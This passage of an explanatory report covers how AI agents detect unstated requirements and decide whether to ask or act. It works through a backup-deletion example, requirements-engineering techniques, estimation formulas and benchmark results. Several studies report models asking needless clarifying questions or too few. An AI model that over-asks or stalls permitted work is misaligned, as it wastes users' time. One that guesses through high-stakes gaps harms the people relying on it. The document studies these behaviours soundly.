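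An agent can adapt most of these techniques to the backup task. It can write scenarios, such as a client's auditor asking in three years for last March's data, and check whether the company could still provide it. Instead of building a prototype, it can do a dry run, which lists the files it would delete without deleting them. A dry run may reveal more than Sutcliffe and Sawyer expected of prototypes, because the agent can send the list to account managers who never saw the engineer's instruction. The agent can't follow staff around, but it can read the log of restored backups to see who has needed old ones and how old they were.

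Checklists are another common tool. A typical one lists qualities that a system may need, such as security, reliability, speed and compliance with the law, and the analyst considers what each would require in the current case. "Compliance with the law" could well lead an agent to consider retention periods. A checklist contains only the kinds of requirement that its compilers foresaw, but the analyst doesn't have to remember them. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (Palomares, Franch et al., 2021) describes a survey of 374 people in China, which found that projects seldom drew out security requirements early but often relied on published security standards.

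Asking about a visible gap can also reveal a hidden one. In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016), one analyst held 34 simulated interviews with people who had ideas for new software, and noted 232 remarks that seemed ambiguous. Raising an ambiguity often led the customer to disclose something they hadn't thought to mention. The interviews were not a controlled study, and the paper presents its counts as information only. Still, an agent that asks which backups count as "old" might learn that the auditors use the year-end ones.

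This only works when the wording gives the agent something to ask about. *Common Sense Knowledge, Ontology and Text Mining for Implicit Requirements* (Emebo, Varde and Daramola, 2021) describes a tool that searches requirements documents for vague expressions, such as "normally" and "to a great extent", which may conceal a requirement. A similar tool could flag "old" in the engineer's instruction, but no word in that instruction points to a contract.

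### Obstacle analysis of the backup task

Obstacle analysis gives an agent a way to search when the instruction offers no clue. It comes from van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, who observed that people's first statements of their goals tend to be too ideal. An ambulance service may want an ambulance on its way promptly after every call, for example, but sometimes no vehicle is near enough or the caller gives a confused location. An obstacle is an undesirable but possible condition that prevents a goal from being met. If D stands for the facts that hold whatever the software does, such as physical laws and regulations, then O is an obstacle to the goal G when

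D ∧ O → ¬G

and O is possible given D. To find obstacles, the analyst supposes that the goal has failed and works backwards to conditions that could have caused the failure.

For the backup task, the analysis could go as follows.

1. *State the goals, including those the engineer took for granted.* She wrote that she wanted free space. But the company makes backups so that anyone entitled to a client's data can get it back, and the agent should write that down too. The contract is no obstacle to freeing space, so an agent that analysed only the written goal would find locked files and miss the contract.
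2. *State what has to be true for the deletion to be harmless.* One such assumption is that nobody is entitled to a backup more than a year old.
3. *Suppose that each assumption is false, and list what could make it so.* Somebody might be entitled to an old backup because of a contract, a law or a court case.
4. *Find the record or the person that could settle each point.*

| Assumption | What could make it false | Where to check |
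|---|---|---|
| Nobody is entitled to a backup more than a year old | A contract, a law or a court case requires the company to keep it | The legal department's register |
| A newer backup holds everything that the old one does | The client has since deleted files, or the newer backup is damaged | The list of files in each backup, a trial restore |
| No other backup depends on this one | Newer backups store only what has changed since an older, full one | The settings of the backup software |
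| Nobody plans to use it | Sunday's restore test needs it | The test calendar, the operations team |

5. *Decide what to do about the obstacles that turn out to be real.* Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest weakening the goal, adding a new one, or giving part of the work to someone else. The agent could delete old backups except those under a retention term, move the protected ones to cheaper storage, or have the legal department approve the list.

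The agent finds the contract at the fourth step without having known about it. It only had to know that contracts can give people a right to old data, which is common knowledge in the business and something a language model has probably read about many times. The agent now has a question it didn't know to ask before, and it knows where to look for the answer.

The third step could continue indefinitely, because the qualification problem applies here too. In *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde therefore describe obstacle analysis as identifying, assessing and resolving obstacles. An agent that assesses how likely and how serious each obstacle is can ignore those as far-fetched as McCarthy's sea monster. But the assessment is a judgement, and an agent that thinks retention clauses are rare might ignore the only obstacle that matters for its task.

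### How well the techniques work

Companies that use these techniques still miss requirements. Palomares and colleagues cite surveys in Austria and Brazil in which practitioners mentioned incomplete or hidden requirements more than any other problem. They also interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish companies and found that people usually combine several techniques in a project, and that meetings and workshops are the most popular.

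There is little evidence on which technique finds the most unstated requirements. *Knowns and Unknowns* (Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, 2023) describes how DNV, a company whose surveyors inspect ships, was replacing the surveyors' software. Its developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, followed by user tests every two or three months. The researchers then shadowed seven surveyors for more than 80 hours, following them up crane towers and through storage tanks.

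The developers had missed several things about how the surveyors worked. The surveyors preferred to discuss problems by phone and ignored the chat function the developers had designed for this. They described their work as simpler than it was, when in practice they changed their plans constantly. Their application for reporting faults on a ship worked, but its awkward menus kept them from using it as its designers had intended.

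This shows that observation can find requirements that a workshop and user tests have missed. It doesn't show that observation is better, because nobody spent another 80 hours interviewing surveyors for comparison. Sporsem and colleagues note that earlier reviews found no technique with a clear advantage over structured interviews. Consulting more experts can be difficult because they may disagree. In *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare* (2020), Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues asked specialists how early dementia might show in a person's use of a computer. The specialists' limited agreement was one of the problems that forced the researchers to change their method.

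An agent can at least combine techniques faster than people can. *U2F* (Ye and Liu, 2025) automated a search for unknown unknowns in 218 software engineering tasks, taking two to three minutes per task. One agent breaks down the problem and a first solution, looking for hidden assumptions. A second looks for overlooked factors by drawing analogies with other fields, reasoning backwards from the goal, and checking its ideas against web searches. A third incorporates the results into a plan.

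The system suggested 1.55 unknown unknowns per task, and a panel of 15 experts and students approved 62% of them. The next best method, a single model with detailed instructions for analysing a software problem, suggested 0.80 per task, and the panel approved 48% of those. The system therefore produced about 1.0 approved suggestion per task, compared with 0.4 for the single model. When Ye and Liu removed the second agent, the system's output fell by half.

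However, most of what Ye and Liu count as unknown unknowns are new approaches to the problem. In their example, a team wants better cameras because its night-time footage is blurred, and the system suggests better lighting, which would also deter intruders. Their definition excludes anything that standard engineering practice would turn up, so a retention clause that a routine check of the contracts would reveal probably wouldn't count. The system also found the fewest unknown unknowns in compliance tasks, at 1.05 per task. Nobody had a list of what each task left out, so the panel could judge the suggestions but not how many requirements the system had missed.

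### Estimating how many are left

Nobody can count the requirements that a search has missed, but two searches can give an estimate. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If many of the second batch are marked, the first batch must have been a large part of the population. Let n₁ and n₂ be the sizes of the two catches and m the number of fish in both. The estimate of the total is

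N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose two people independently review the backup task. One lists 12 requirements, the other lists 10, and eight are on both lists. The second reviewer has found two thirds of the first reviewer's requirements. If that reviewer also found two thirds of all the requirements, the total is 15, because 10 is two thirds of 15. If the lists had only four requirements in common, the same reasoning would give a total of 30.

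| On both lists | Estimated total | Found so far | Estimated still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 × 10 / 8 = 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 × 10 / 4 = 30 | 18 | 12 |

The reviewers with less overlap have found more requirements between them, 18 instead of 14, and yet they have much more left to find.

*A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* credits Eick and colleagues with bringing capture-recapture to software, where they used it to estimate how many defects remained after engineers inspected a design. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) later tested it on real inspections of requirements documents. In the simplest model, every inspector has the same chance of finding every defect. Other models allow inspectors to differ in skill, defects to differ in difficulty, or both.

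The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the estimates could fall far short. Briand and colleagues recommended a model that allows for some defects being harder to find than others, used with a formula called the jackknife estimator. They also tried to correct the estimates using the errors from earlier inspections, but this had theoretical limits that showed up in their data, though *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) had earlier reported that a correction based on experience improved the estimate. Two lists, as in the backup example, are therefore a weak basis for an exact figure, although El Emam and Laitenberger studied the two-inspector case in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (1999).

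Running the same model twice and comparing its lists makes the estimate too low, because both runs have the same knowledge and blind spots. Suppose a task has 30 requirements. Ten are easy, and each run has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The other 20 are hard, and the chance is 10%. On average, each run lists 9 easy and 2 hard requirements, or 11 in all. The two lists share 8.1 easy ones (10 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 0.2 hard ones (20 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 8.3 in all. The estimate of the total is therefore 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 14.6. The runs have found 13.7 between them, so the estimate implies that about one requirement is missing, when the true number is about 16.

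More generally, let p be the chance that a run finds a given requirement. For two runs of one model, the estimate comes out at about

N̂ ≈ N × p̄² / (p̄² + Var(p)),

where N is the true number, p̄ is the average of p over all the requirements, and Var(p) is its variance, a measure of how much it differs between them. The estimate is right only if every requirement is equally easy to find. At the other extreme, a model that produces the same list each time gives an estimate equal to the length of that list, as if nothing were missing.

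Using two different models should help, but probably not by much if they were trained on similar text and are reading the same files. Two reviewers with different backgrounds can instead make the estimate too high. If a lawyer lists mostly contract terms and a system administrator lists mostly technical dependencies, their lists will hardly overlap. They are still the better pair for the backup task, because together they will find more requirements, and a high estimate only leads to more searching. The estimate cannot account for a requirement that neither reviewer could have found, such as the seven-year term if nobody opens the contracts.

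A company that has used agents for a while can also estimate how likely the next missed requirement is to be of a new kind. The formula is known as the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, whom he credited with the idea. If a log contains n observations, and f₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, then

P(new kind) ≈ f₁ / n.

Suppose the company has logged 40 requirements that its agents missed. Most belong to kinds that recur, such as retention periods and files that another job still needed, but six are the only ones of their kind. The chance that the next missed requirement will be of a new kind is then about 6/40, or 15%. This is because if you took one entry out of the log at random, there would be a 6 in 40 chance that its kind didn't appear among the other 39.

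The figure depends on how finely the company sorts its entries, because with narrower categories, more entries are the only one in their category. It also means little if future tasks differ from past ones, for example if the agents move from clearing disks to paying invoices. Finally, the log contains only the omissions that somebody noticed.

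## Deciding whether to ask or go ahead

Even a thorough search leaves doubts. After reading the legal register and the test calendar, the agent in the backup task may still think a requirement might protect one client's old backups. It can ask somebody, which takes that person's time and delays the work, or go ahead and risk deleting something the company has to keep.

### The ask-or-act rule

The choice depends on four quantities: *p*, the chance that a relevant requirement is missing from what the agent knows; *q*, the chance that asking would reveal it if it exists; *L*, the loss from breaking it; and *c*, the cost of asking. An agent that goes ahead can expect to lose *pL*. An agent that asks pays *c* in any case, and it still breaks the requirement if there is one and the answer doesn't reveal it. Asking is therefore cheaper when

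c + p(1 − q)L < pL, which simplifies to p × q × L > c.

Suppose that p is 0.15, L is 100 and c is 5.

| What the agent does | q | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead | – | 0.15 × 100 = 15 |
| Asks someone who always knows | 1 | 5 |
| Asks someone who recalls the rule half the time | 0.5 | 5 + 0.15 × 0.5 × 100 = 12.5 |
| Asks someone who has never heard of it | 0 | 5 + 15 = 20 |

Asking is no longer worthwhile when q falls below one third, because 0.15 × q × 100 is then less than 5. For the seven-year contract, q is zero if the agent asks the engineer and close to one if it asks the account manager.

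If the person says there is nothing to keep, and they recall such rules half the time, the chance of a hidden requirement, p, falls to 0.075 / 0.925, or about 8%. A further question to the account manager would still be worth about 8, which is more than it costs.

People don't always pass on what they know, even when they have it written down. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, had 19 people play the person in charge of a planning task, such as scheduling drivers. The participants had notes listing facts missing from the agent's records, and software that checked each plan the agent proposed. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. A language model given a simple prompt for the same role left the fact out 7% of the time. These replies were reactions to plans rather than answers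 to direct questions, so they don't measure q itself, but they suggest that tests with simulated users can overestimate it.

The rule compares only two actions. If the agent could also move the doubtful backups to cheaper storage at a cost of 3, that would be better than either asking or deleting. The rule also considers only one missing requirement at a time. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles, and its records omit a 25-minute limit on each ride. If the records are otherwise right, the limit doesn't change the best plan, but it does once the other hidden facts are known. An agent that valued each question separately, using only its records, would never ask about the limit.

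### When the agent has not imagined the requirement

An agent that has never thought of retention clauses gives them a p of zero. The product p × q × L is then zero however large the loss, so under this rule the agent never asks about them. Evidence can't raise p either, because under Bayes' rule the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old one. The agent has to think of the requirement first, for example through obstacle analysis.

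One proposed fix is to reserve some probability for requirements the agent hasn't thought of. A company could estimate this probability from its own records, using the Good–Turing method. Suppose the log of 40 missed requirements covers 800 tasks, so about 5% of tasks had one, and the next missed requirement has a 15% chance of being of a new kind. A given task then has about a 0.75% chance of having a missed requirement of a new kind. If the loss is 100 and q is one, a question is worth 0.75, far less than its cost of 5. If the loss is 1,000, the question is worth 7.5, and the agent should ask.

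When the agent has nothing specific to ask about, it can only ask a general question about what the company has to keep, and people forget to mention what they take for granted. If such a question works half the time, asking is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds about 1,300. The reserve for "something I haven't thought of" is also the same for every task of a given kind, so it gives the agent no reason to worry about one client's backups more than another's. Evidence can hardly change the reserve, because an unspecified possibility doesn't make any particular observation more likely.

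Another repair, suggested by the title of *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), is to make the agent more cautious as the possible loss grows, however unlikely the loss seems. The agent then doesn't have to estimate p, but one can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any action, so an agent that took this literally would ask about everything. Holding back can also do harm, since tonight's backup will fail if the disks stay full. The agent also needs to know the size of the loss, which depends on the requirement it is missing. If it doesn't know about the contract, a three-year-old backup looks almost worthless. A rough way around this is to judge whether the action can be undone, which the agent can usually tell without knowing what rule the action might break.

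Economists have tried to repair the theory itself. In their standard model, the possible states of the world fall into groups that the agent cannot tell apart, and the agent knows a fact E if E holds in every state of the group it is in. If E fails in even one of those states, the agent doesn't know E. But the same is true from every other state in the group, so the agent also knows that it doesn't know E:

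¬K(E) → K(¬K(E))

An agent in this model can always write down its question, so it has no unknown unknowns. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) credits Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini with proving in 1998 that such models rule out unawareness.

Later models give the agent a coarser picture of the possibilities than the true one. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) proposes "extended Bayesianism", which limits how an agent may revise its beliefs when it learns something it could not previously conceive of. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) cites work on a related rule, reverse Bayesianism, under which discovering a new possibility leaves the relative odds of the old ones unchanged. For example, if the agent thought a restore job was three times as likely as an auditor to need a backup, it still thinks so after learning about retention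 clauses.

These rules would help the agent revise its beliefs sensibly once somebody mentioned the contract, but they wouldn't prompt it to ask. Reverse Bayesianism also doesn't determine how likely a retention clause is. In these models, only the modeller sees the complete list of possibilities, and nobody at the hosting company has such a list.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

An agent can also decide without p, by asking whenever a situation is unlike any in which it has already seen the right action. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when this is enough to avoid catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm.

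In their model, an agent faces T situations one after another. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x, so the product of all the payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole series safely. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own:

R = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ),

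where m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x and yₜ is what the agent does. The agent never sees the payoffs. It can learn only from the mentor, and it relies on an assumption called local generalization, under which copying what the mentor did in a similar situation x′ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now:

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ λ‖x − x′‖.

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and λ is a constant.

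Plaut and colleagues first prove that this assumption isn't enough. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret of any method tends to 1. This means there are cases where the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof uses a line of situations cut into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking in one. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, λ is 1, and the agent faces a million situations but asks only 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes the risky action about 450,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of getting through all million situations safely is about e^(−11.25),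 or 1 in 77,000.

The rate of asking can safely fall if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible combination of two actions. A finite VC dimension is enough if no small set of situations can come up too often. If an adversary may choose the situations freely, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Plaut and colleagues' method then guarantees that

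- regret grows no faster than T^(−1/(2n+1)), so it shrinks towards zero, and
- the number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)),

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. The number of questions divided by T therefore falls towards zero as well. The agent mostly follows a policy learned from earlier answers. It asks at random now and then, and also whenever the nearest case in which the mentor chose the action it is considering is too far from the present one.

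The rate of asking may fall very slowly. With a million situations, the formula gives 100,000 questions for one feature and about 720,000 for ten. A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extended the approach to agents that must also do their job well, in settings where one action can permanently change what is possible later. The agent's average shortfall per step against the mentor and its rate of asking both tend to zero.

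This approach is attractive for the backup task because the agent wouldn't have to imagine a retention clause, only notice that it had never handled a case like this one. But the protected client's backups may have similar names, sizes and dates to everyone else's. Unless the agent's description of the situation includes the contract, a forbidden deletion may look the same as a safe one, in which case local generalization fails. The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor, so it wouldn't protect the backups if the mentor were the engineer, who would have deleted them too.

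### Models that ask too much or too little

Pu and colleagues built LHAW to measure how much agents lose when information is missing and how much they recover by asking. A language model splits a complete instruction into pieces and scores each from 0 to 1 on how badly the task needs it (criticality) and how easily an agent could guess it (guessability). The pieces to remove first are those with the highest

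criticality × (1 − guessability).

The published variants delete one or two pieces. Pu and colleagues also tried replacing a piece with a vague phrase such as "the file". This could be harder for agents because they made confident but wrong assumptions.

Agents then attempt each variant several times, and the results determine its class. The final set has 285 variants from the benchmarks MCP-Atlas (tool use), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work), and SWE-Bench Pro (code repair).

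| Class | What happened in the trials | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every attempt failed | 121 |
| Divergent | Some attempts succeeded, and the end results differed | 94 |
| Benign | The agent worked out what was missing and succeeded every time | 70 |

Pu and colleagues discarded variants in which every attempt reached the same "wrong" result and a language model judged that this result satisfied the shortened instruction. For example, if "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that returns all users has done a different task. Discarding these variants is reasonable for their purpose, but unknown unknowns often take this form, as when an agent carries out the engineer's instruction by deleting every old backup. LHAW therefore mostly tests gaps that disrupt the work.

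The table shows pass@3, the percentage of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeds, for the 100 MCP-Atlas variants. Three models score 100% on the complete instructions because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those three could do.

| Model | Complete instruction | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Attempts with a question (%) | Points gained per question |
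|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 | 0.15 |

Asking questions helped every model a lot, but none got back to its original score, even though the simulated user had the complete instruction and answered any question about the missing pieces. Part of the remaining gap came from poor questions. A language model that reviewed the attempts often found several questions combined into one.

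GPT-5.2 asked the most and gained the least per question. The reviewing model judged that it asked unnecessarily in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash more often asked too little, in 31% of such attempts. The difference was larger on SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2's score there rose from 69% to 91%. Asking too much was clearly better than asking too little on that benchmark, though it did not penalize agents for taking up the user's time.

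Pu and colleagues then varied how available the user seemed. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was "explicitly waiting to answer your questions" or that the user was very busy and the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 attempts, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy user 124. Its average score for partial progress rose from 39.3% without questions to 64.9% with the waiting user and 56.0% with the busy one. The 142 additional questions to the waiting user added 8.9 points, or about 0.06 each, compared with 0.13 for each question to the busy user.

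The model asked less when asking seemed more burdensome, and the questions it dropped were less useful on average. It also asked more often when the missing information was critical. But the prompts' instructions partly determined this behavior, since the prompt about the waiting user also said "Do not guess". The experiment doesn't show that the model would weigh the tradeoffs properly if it knew only that the user was busy.

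LHAW dates from February 2026, and newer models have since replaced all five it tested, but later tests suggest that the problem remains. *SWE-Clar* (2026), published in October, tested nine leading models on real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork and found that asking the client again recovered only part of what the models lost to incomplete requirements.

### Recognising an incomplete instruction

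An agent has to notice that something is missing before it can decide whether to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real software bug reports and a short summary of each that left out much of the detail. The agent received either the full report or the summary and could question a simulated user. Ideally, it would ask about every summary and none of the full reports. One prompt allowed questions, while another stressed that asking was critical to success. The table gives percentages.

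| Model | Correct, neutral prompt | Correct, strong prompt | Asked about a full report, strong prompt | Did not ask about a summary, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 89 | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60 | 76 | 36 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54 | 63 | 6 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 | 52 | 93 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 | 51 | 4 | 94 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

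An agent that never asks, or always asks, scores 50% at telling the summaries from the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt, and Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything when encouraged. All three Claude models told the two versions apart better with the strong prompt, but only Claude Sonnet 4 asked about more of the summaries and fewer of the full reports. Encouraging DeepSeek-V2 to ask made it ask less.

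These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The test was also easier than most real cases because the summaries visibly lacked detail, while even a long, precise bug report can omit an essential rule.

Tang and colleagues gave newer models a harder test in November 2026. Their 43 planning tasks pair facts that change the best plan with similar facts that don't. In the ride-planning task, for example, it matters that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, but not that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered before submitting a plan, and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol did best overall, but 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. It planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts from the start.

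On the larger tasks, the models learned irrelevant facts at least as often as relevant ones. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task on most of these, more than on the smaller tasks, but learned only 37% of the relevant facts. The simulated user rejected general questions such as "any other constraints?", so the test was stricter than many conversations with a colleague. Still, current models seem much better at using a fact than at working out that they need it.

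### Estimating uncertainty before asking

Several methods from 2026 have the agent make an estimate before it decides whether to ask. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent give separate scores at each step for its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request. A single confidence score doesn't show whether a task is hard or unclear. An agent choosing among fifty similar shirts may be unsure even though the request is complete, while an agent told only to "find a shirt" may be quite confident in its choice.

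Matsnev tested a rule under which an agent asks for clarification when the uncertainty about the request reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test used five models on shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately incomplete. In the household tasks, the average F1 score was 73% higher with this rule than with a single confidence score. F1 combines the share of incomplete requests the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were needed.

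However, the numbers were not very reliable. With the threshold at 0.5, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on about 48% of the incomplete household requests but only about 10% of the incomplete shopping requests. On the household requests, raising the threshold to 0.75 cut GPT-5.1's rate to 4% but improved DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 score from 0.72 to 0.88. GPT-5.1 was also overconfident in its actions on every benchmark. The extra reporting seemed to distract the agents slightly, since their average task success was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% when they reported a single score.

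A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust for the stakes. Under the ask-or-act rule, the agent should ask when p, the probability that its guess is wrong, exceeds c / (qL), where c is the burden of asking, q is the probability that asking works, and L is the loss from a wrong guess. If c is 5 and asking always works, the threshold is 50% when the loss would be 10 and 5% when it would be 100. An agent with one threshold for everything will ask too often about low-stakes choices, such as shirts, or too rarely about high-stakes ones, such as backups.

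Other methods choose questions by information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a version of this to train a small model that asks questions for the agent. They rewarded the model when answers made the user's true goal seem more probable. Across five agent models, adding the small model raised task success by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task.

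The most informative question isn't always the most useful. Suppose an agent has to clean two identical test servers and doesn't know which one the engineer wants done first. If both answers are equally likely, asking gives the agent one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no question can give on average. If the agent thinks there is a 15% chance that a contract protects a client's backups, asking about that gives only 0.61 bits on average. But the order of the servers doesn't affect the result, while a mistake about the contract causes a loss of 100.

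The value of information corrects for this by measuring how much better the agent can expect to do once it has the answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate this before each question:

VoI = Σ P(answer) × (value of the best action given that answer) − (value of the best action now).

The sum runs over the possible answers, and the agent asks only if it exceeds the burden of asking. The p × q × L rule is a simple case where the agent would otherwise go ahead and an answer that reveals the requirement prevents the whole loss. Dong and colleagues compared their method with asking fixed numbers of questions and with using confidence thresholds in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

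*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the user will correct the agent afterwards. When corrections took little effort, the agent asked fewer questions and let the user point out mistakes. That makes sense when mistakes are easy to fix, as in a badly worded report, but not when the agent might delete a backup. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, the agent satisfied 56% of the preferences of users unlike those in its examples. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, methods based on uncertainty alone were about as accurate as the value-of-information method but asked up to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

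Longer reasoning did not replace this calculation. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini decide for itself whether to ask, it asked very few questions at reasoning efforts above low. They suggest that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it had understood the request.

Both value-of-information methods still depend on which possibilities the agent considers. Dong and colleagues' agent assigns probabilities to a set of candidate intentions, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent had a language model propose five candidates at a time for the factual questions. In the backup task, if none of the candidates included a retention clause, that clause would not raise the calculated value of any question, however much the company stood to lose.

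## Choosing what to ask and when

A scoping question, such as "What must not change?", lets the engineer name a requirement that the agent had never considered.

Answers to scoping questions are harder to interpret, though. A direct answer to a clarifying question such as "Which server do you mean?" fills a specific gap. A scoping question makes the other person search their memory, and the agent can't see how thoroughly they searched. "Nothing else" may mean that there are no more requirements, or only that none came to mind.

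### Scoping questions for the backup task

Five questions cover most of what the agent would want to know before it deletes anything.

| Question for the engineer | What it could reveal | What she may still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| What do you need the space for, and by when? | Friday's migration, which needs two terabytes in a single block | Other jobs that will need the same disks |
| What must still work when I've finished? | Tonight's backup, Sunday's restore test | Things too obvious to mention, such as never deleting the only copy |
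| Who else relies on these backups? | The account managers, the auditors | People who use them once every few years |
| Who last needed an old backup, and what for? | A client that restores its year-end files | Clients that have a right to old data but have never asked for it |
| Who has to agree before we delete a client's data? | An approval rule, the legal department | Rules that nobody has told her about |

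None of these questions will get the seven-year term from the engineer, who doesn't know it. But she knows that the account managers deal with the clients, so asking her "Who else relies on these backups?" can lead the agent to the person who negotiated the term. Under the ask-or-act rule, a question about whom to ask may therefore be very valuable. If the agent can ask her only two of the five questions, it should probably ask what the space is for and who else relies on the backups.

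Benchmarks offer little guidance on scoping questions because their designers tend to prohibit them. Tang and colleagues, for instance, prohibited them because the agent could otherwise have received every hidden fact in one reply. The engineer, however, has no list of facts to read out, so she would probably forget some requirements.

### What people are able to answer

Analysts who interview customers about new software face the same problem. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) describes a large body of advice for them on how to phrase questions, what to ask and which common mistakes to avoid. It also notes that drawing out tacit preferences takes significant effort. Palomares and colleagues counted tacit knowledge among the difficulties of elicitation. None of the earlier studies they compared with their own had identified it, perhaps because practitioners seldom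 learn what an interviewee left out.

The interview research covered earlier gives only two hints about which questions work: open-ended ones, and ones about an ambiguous remark.

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) provides more detailed evidence on wording. The researchers removed information from 500 bug reports and had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about what was missing. They counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. They then grouped the features that were more common in answerable questions into four pieces of advice. The last column applies each to the backup task.

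| Advice | Answerable | Unanswerable | For the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence the user can share | "Share the stack trace" (the chain of calls that led to a crash) | "What is the middleware execution order?" | Can you send me the alert about the full disks? |
| Ask for a precise value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" | How many terabytes do you need? |
| Keep the request small | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" | Which client last asked for an old backup? |
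| Ask for something the user can do or observe | "Run pytest -v and share output" | "What would happen if you refactored?" | What does the test calendar show for Sunday? |

The differences between the two groups of questions were small, and the complete report is only a stand-in for what a real user knows. Still, the advice fits everyday experience, and it suggests a better way to phrase scoping questions. To answer "What must not change?", the engineer has to survey everything she knows, but she can answer "Which client last asked for an old backup?" by recalling one event. She may remember that event even if she never learned the rule behind it, and the agent can follow up on it.

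### Which missing information matters most

An agent should also consider how much each answer would help. Vijayvargiya and colleagues sorted the gaps in 112 badly underspecified bug reports into six kinds. They then removed one to three kinds of information from 700 reports and tested an AI coding agent on them. The agent fixed 43.8% of the bugs with the complete reports and 23.7% with the shortened ones.

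They used Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among several contributors, to estimate how strongly each kind of information predicted success. Error information, such as an error message, scored highest at 0.18, followed by details of how to implement the fix at 0.10 and the expected behavior of the software at 0.06. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the ranking is tentative.

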